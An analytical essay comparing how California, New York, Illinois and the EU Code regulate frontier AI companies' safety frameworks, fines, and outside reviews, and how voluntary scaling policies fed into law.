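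Companies still write their own frameworks under the Code, but they have less choice about the contents. For each systemic risk, a company normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its models have not reached. It must outline the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, to define each level before reaching it. It withdrew that promise at the end of March 2025, and just over three months later the Code introduced a weaker version for every signatory. The requirement makes it harder to leave the next level blank, as OpenAI did for Critical models. But the Code requires only a high-level description, which could be a few vague sentences, and a company can rewrite them later.

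Companies must also set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, justify them, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They give the European Commission's AI Office largely unredacted frameworks and reports on their models. If the Commission judges that a company's standard is too low, it can demand stronger safeguards or have the model withdrawn.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Can an outsider rule that it is too low? | What a change must disclose | Maximum fine |
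|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | No | The new text and a justification | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The company, subject to any state rules | Not under the present framework duties | The new text and a justification | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | The company | No, the auditor checks compliance | The new text and a justification | $1 million, then $3 million |
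| EU Code and AI Act | The company, with contents set by the Code | Yes, the Commission | What changed and why, to the AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises. But a company that expects to be held to its promises also has a reason to make fewer of them and, as in the drafting model, to make them less strict. Even a promise the company is certain to keep is not enough if it falls short of what would contain the danger.

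The fines are probably too small to have much effect either way. The smallest company covered takes in $1 million in less than a day, while delaying a major model for six weeks could cost far more. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may matter more than the fine. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

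American privacy law provides an older example of the side effect. The online shop Toysmart had promised never to share customers' personal information with third parties. When it went out of business and tried to sell its customer list, the Federal Trade Commission sued it in July 2000 for breaking that promise. About seven weeks later, Amazon revised its own privacy policy to say that customer information would be among the assets transferred if another company bought it. Amazon may have had other reasons, but the new wording protected it from the kind of claim Toysmart had faced.

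The most similar AI case seems to be Anthropic's. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Anthropic calls the *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and handles the legal definition of catastrophic risk in its compliance documents. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause and introduced roadmap goals that it described as "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had made the goals non-binding to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

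The dates make this possible, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Anthropic had separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy while that policy still contained the promise to pause, so it had less legal reason to drop the promise. Its lawyers may still have worried, since the ban on misleading statements covers more than the compliance framework. Karnofsky gives other reasons for the rewrite, which would have applied without any new law.

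The separation between voluntary and legal documents is better evidence. OpenAI also keeps a separate legal document. If a company puts its ambitious aims in a voluntary document and a shorter list of duties in a legal one, a state may be able to enforce only the legal one. Readers can still compare the company's conduct with its voluntary policy, but they have to rely on public embarrassment, rather than the attorney general, to hold the company to it.

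Companies have expanded some of their promises since enforcement began. Google raised several of its recommended security levels in April 2026, and that month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two risks the EU Code specifically requires companies to address. The escape clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies predate SB 53, so enforcement can't have caused them.

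A law can reduce the side effect by requiring companies to include certain content. The EU Code does this with its rule on future tiers. California did something similar for privacy. It first required websites to publish and follow their own policies, then also gave consumers rights such as having their data deleted. Under a minimum like this, a company can still promise only what is required, but it can't avoid liability by promising nothing.

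### What outside reviewers can see and stop

Outside reviews under Anthropic's voluntary policy have a broader scope than the Illinois audit. Reviewers assess whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say whether they disagree with its main claims. They also recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold material from the public.

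A reviewer receives an almost complete report, from which Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Several reviewers may divide the report among themselves, as long as they cover all of it. They may not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but they still depend on what the company chose to write, whereas the Pentagon's test office oversees the trials it reports on.

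Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies. For an Illinois audit, the developer hires its own auditor, who must meet independence criteria, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that the auditor may see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.

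Evidence from Indian factories suggests that who hires and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

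The Illinois audit resembles the ordinary Gujarat system, though the Illinois independence rules and the publication of results may help. A state could follow the experiment by assigning auditors and charging every company the same fee. Checking the auditors would be harder, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but has no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

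Reviewers also can't stop a release, because Anthropic's executives make that decision. Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report, but doesn't yet require this.

Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so a model could be in public use for half a year before an outsider comments on a full report that covers it. Anthropic publishes its own analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but Mowshowitz worried that the outside reviews would come too late. GovAI objected that Anthropic requires these reviews only under narrow conditions. Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work, but GovAI replied that a commitment to work with new reviewers would help to create them.

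A reviewer without a veto can still embarrass a company that makes a doubtful claim. On November 5, 2026, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based the announcement on models it expected to build and had other reasons to disclose it. Anthropic separately commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which makes it closer to the Illinois audit.

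An outside review would have been most useful in May 2025, before Anthropic narrowed its insider standard. A reviewer could have asked how many employees could copy the weights and what would happen if one of them published a copy. But someone would have needed the power to reject the change to stop it, as Britain's offshore safety regulator can reject an oil company's safety case.

### From voluntary policies to law

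The people who promoted voluntary frameworks did not expect companies to regulate themselves indefinitely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) that voluntary commitments would probably not reach every company or have adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer.

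Christiano nevertheless expected the policies to make regulation easier by giving officials information about existing practice, building experience with the necessary procedures and establishing that serious precautions can be legitimate. He said he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had expected the opposite. He praised Anthropic's first policy but wanted independent oversight of changes to it, because he considered approval by the company's own board only "much better than nothing".

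Karnofsky also wrote in 2023 that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. He recognised that governments might instead copy the voluntary policies into law and stop there. If the public strongly supported tougher rules, he expected legislators to treat industry practice as a minimum. Without that support, he thought industry standards that included conditions for pausing would still be a major benefit.

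Critics thought the policies would do harm by shaping the debate. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that companies lobbying governments to adopt their framework would create an impression of safety and distract from stronger restrictions. On this view, a regulator who starts with what companies already do will write an achievable standard from the start.

Both sides can find support in the laws that followed. California's legislature described voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice and made them mandatory because not all developers were reporting enough. New York used nearly the same words. GovAI counts company frameworks as a foundation for the EU rules. Christiano was therefore right that the frameworks would help regulation, but the states mostly adopted their form without requiring the higher level of safety he wanted.

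That doesn't show that the voluntary policies caused the weakness. California and New York both considered a ban on unreasonable risk before settling for transparency, so legislators had a stronger option. Political opposition explains the result more directly. Nobody can say whether, without the frameworks, the laws would have been stronger or would not exist at all. Karnofsky had hoped the promise to pause would become part of industry standards, but the company that first made it has since removed it from its policy.

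Anthropic now says its recommendations would work best if third parties governed every relevant developer and decided which safety arguments were adequate. It wants countries to coordinate their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to be lenient. Anthropic would then no longer judge whether its own safety arguments were sufficient, and it would worry much less about falling behind rivals. GovAI thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should advocate regulation more strongly than it had so far.

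The new laws leave some room for this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law still covers the right models and companies, but its task doesn't include judging whether their safeguards are strong enough. New York's office will have a broader role from 2028, when it must start publishing an annual report. It can recommend changes to the law in that report, and could use it to propose a minimum standard.
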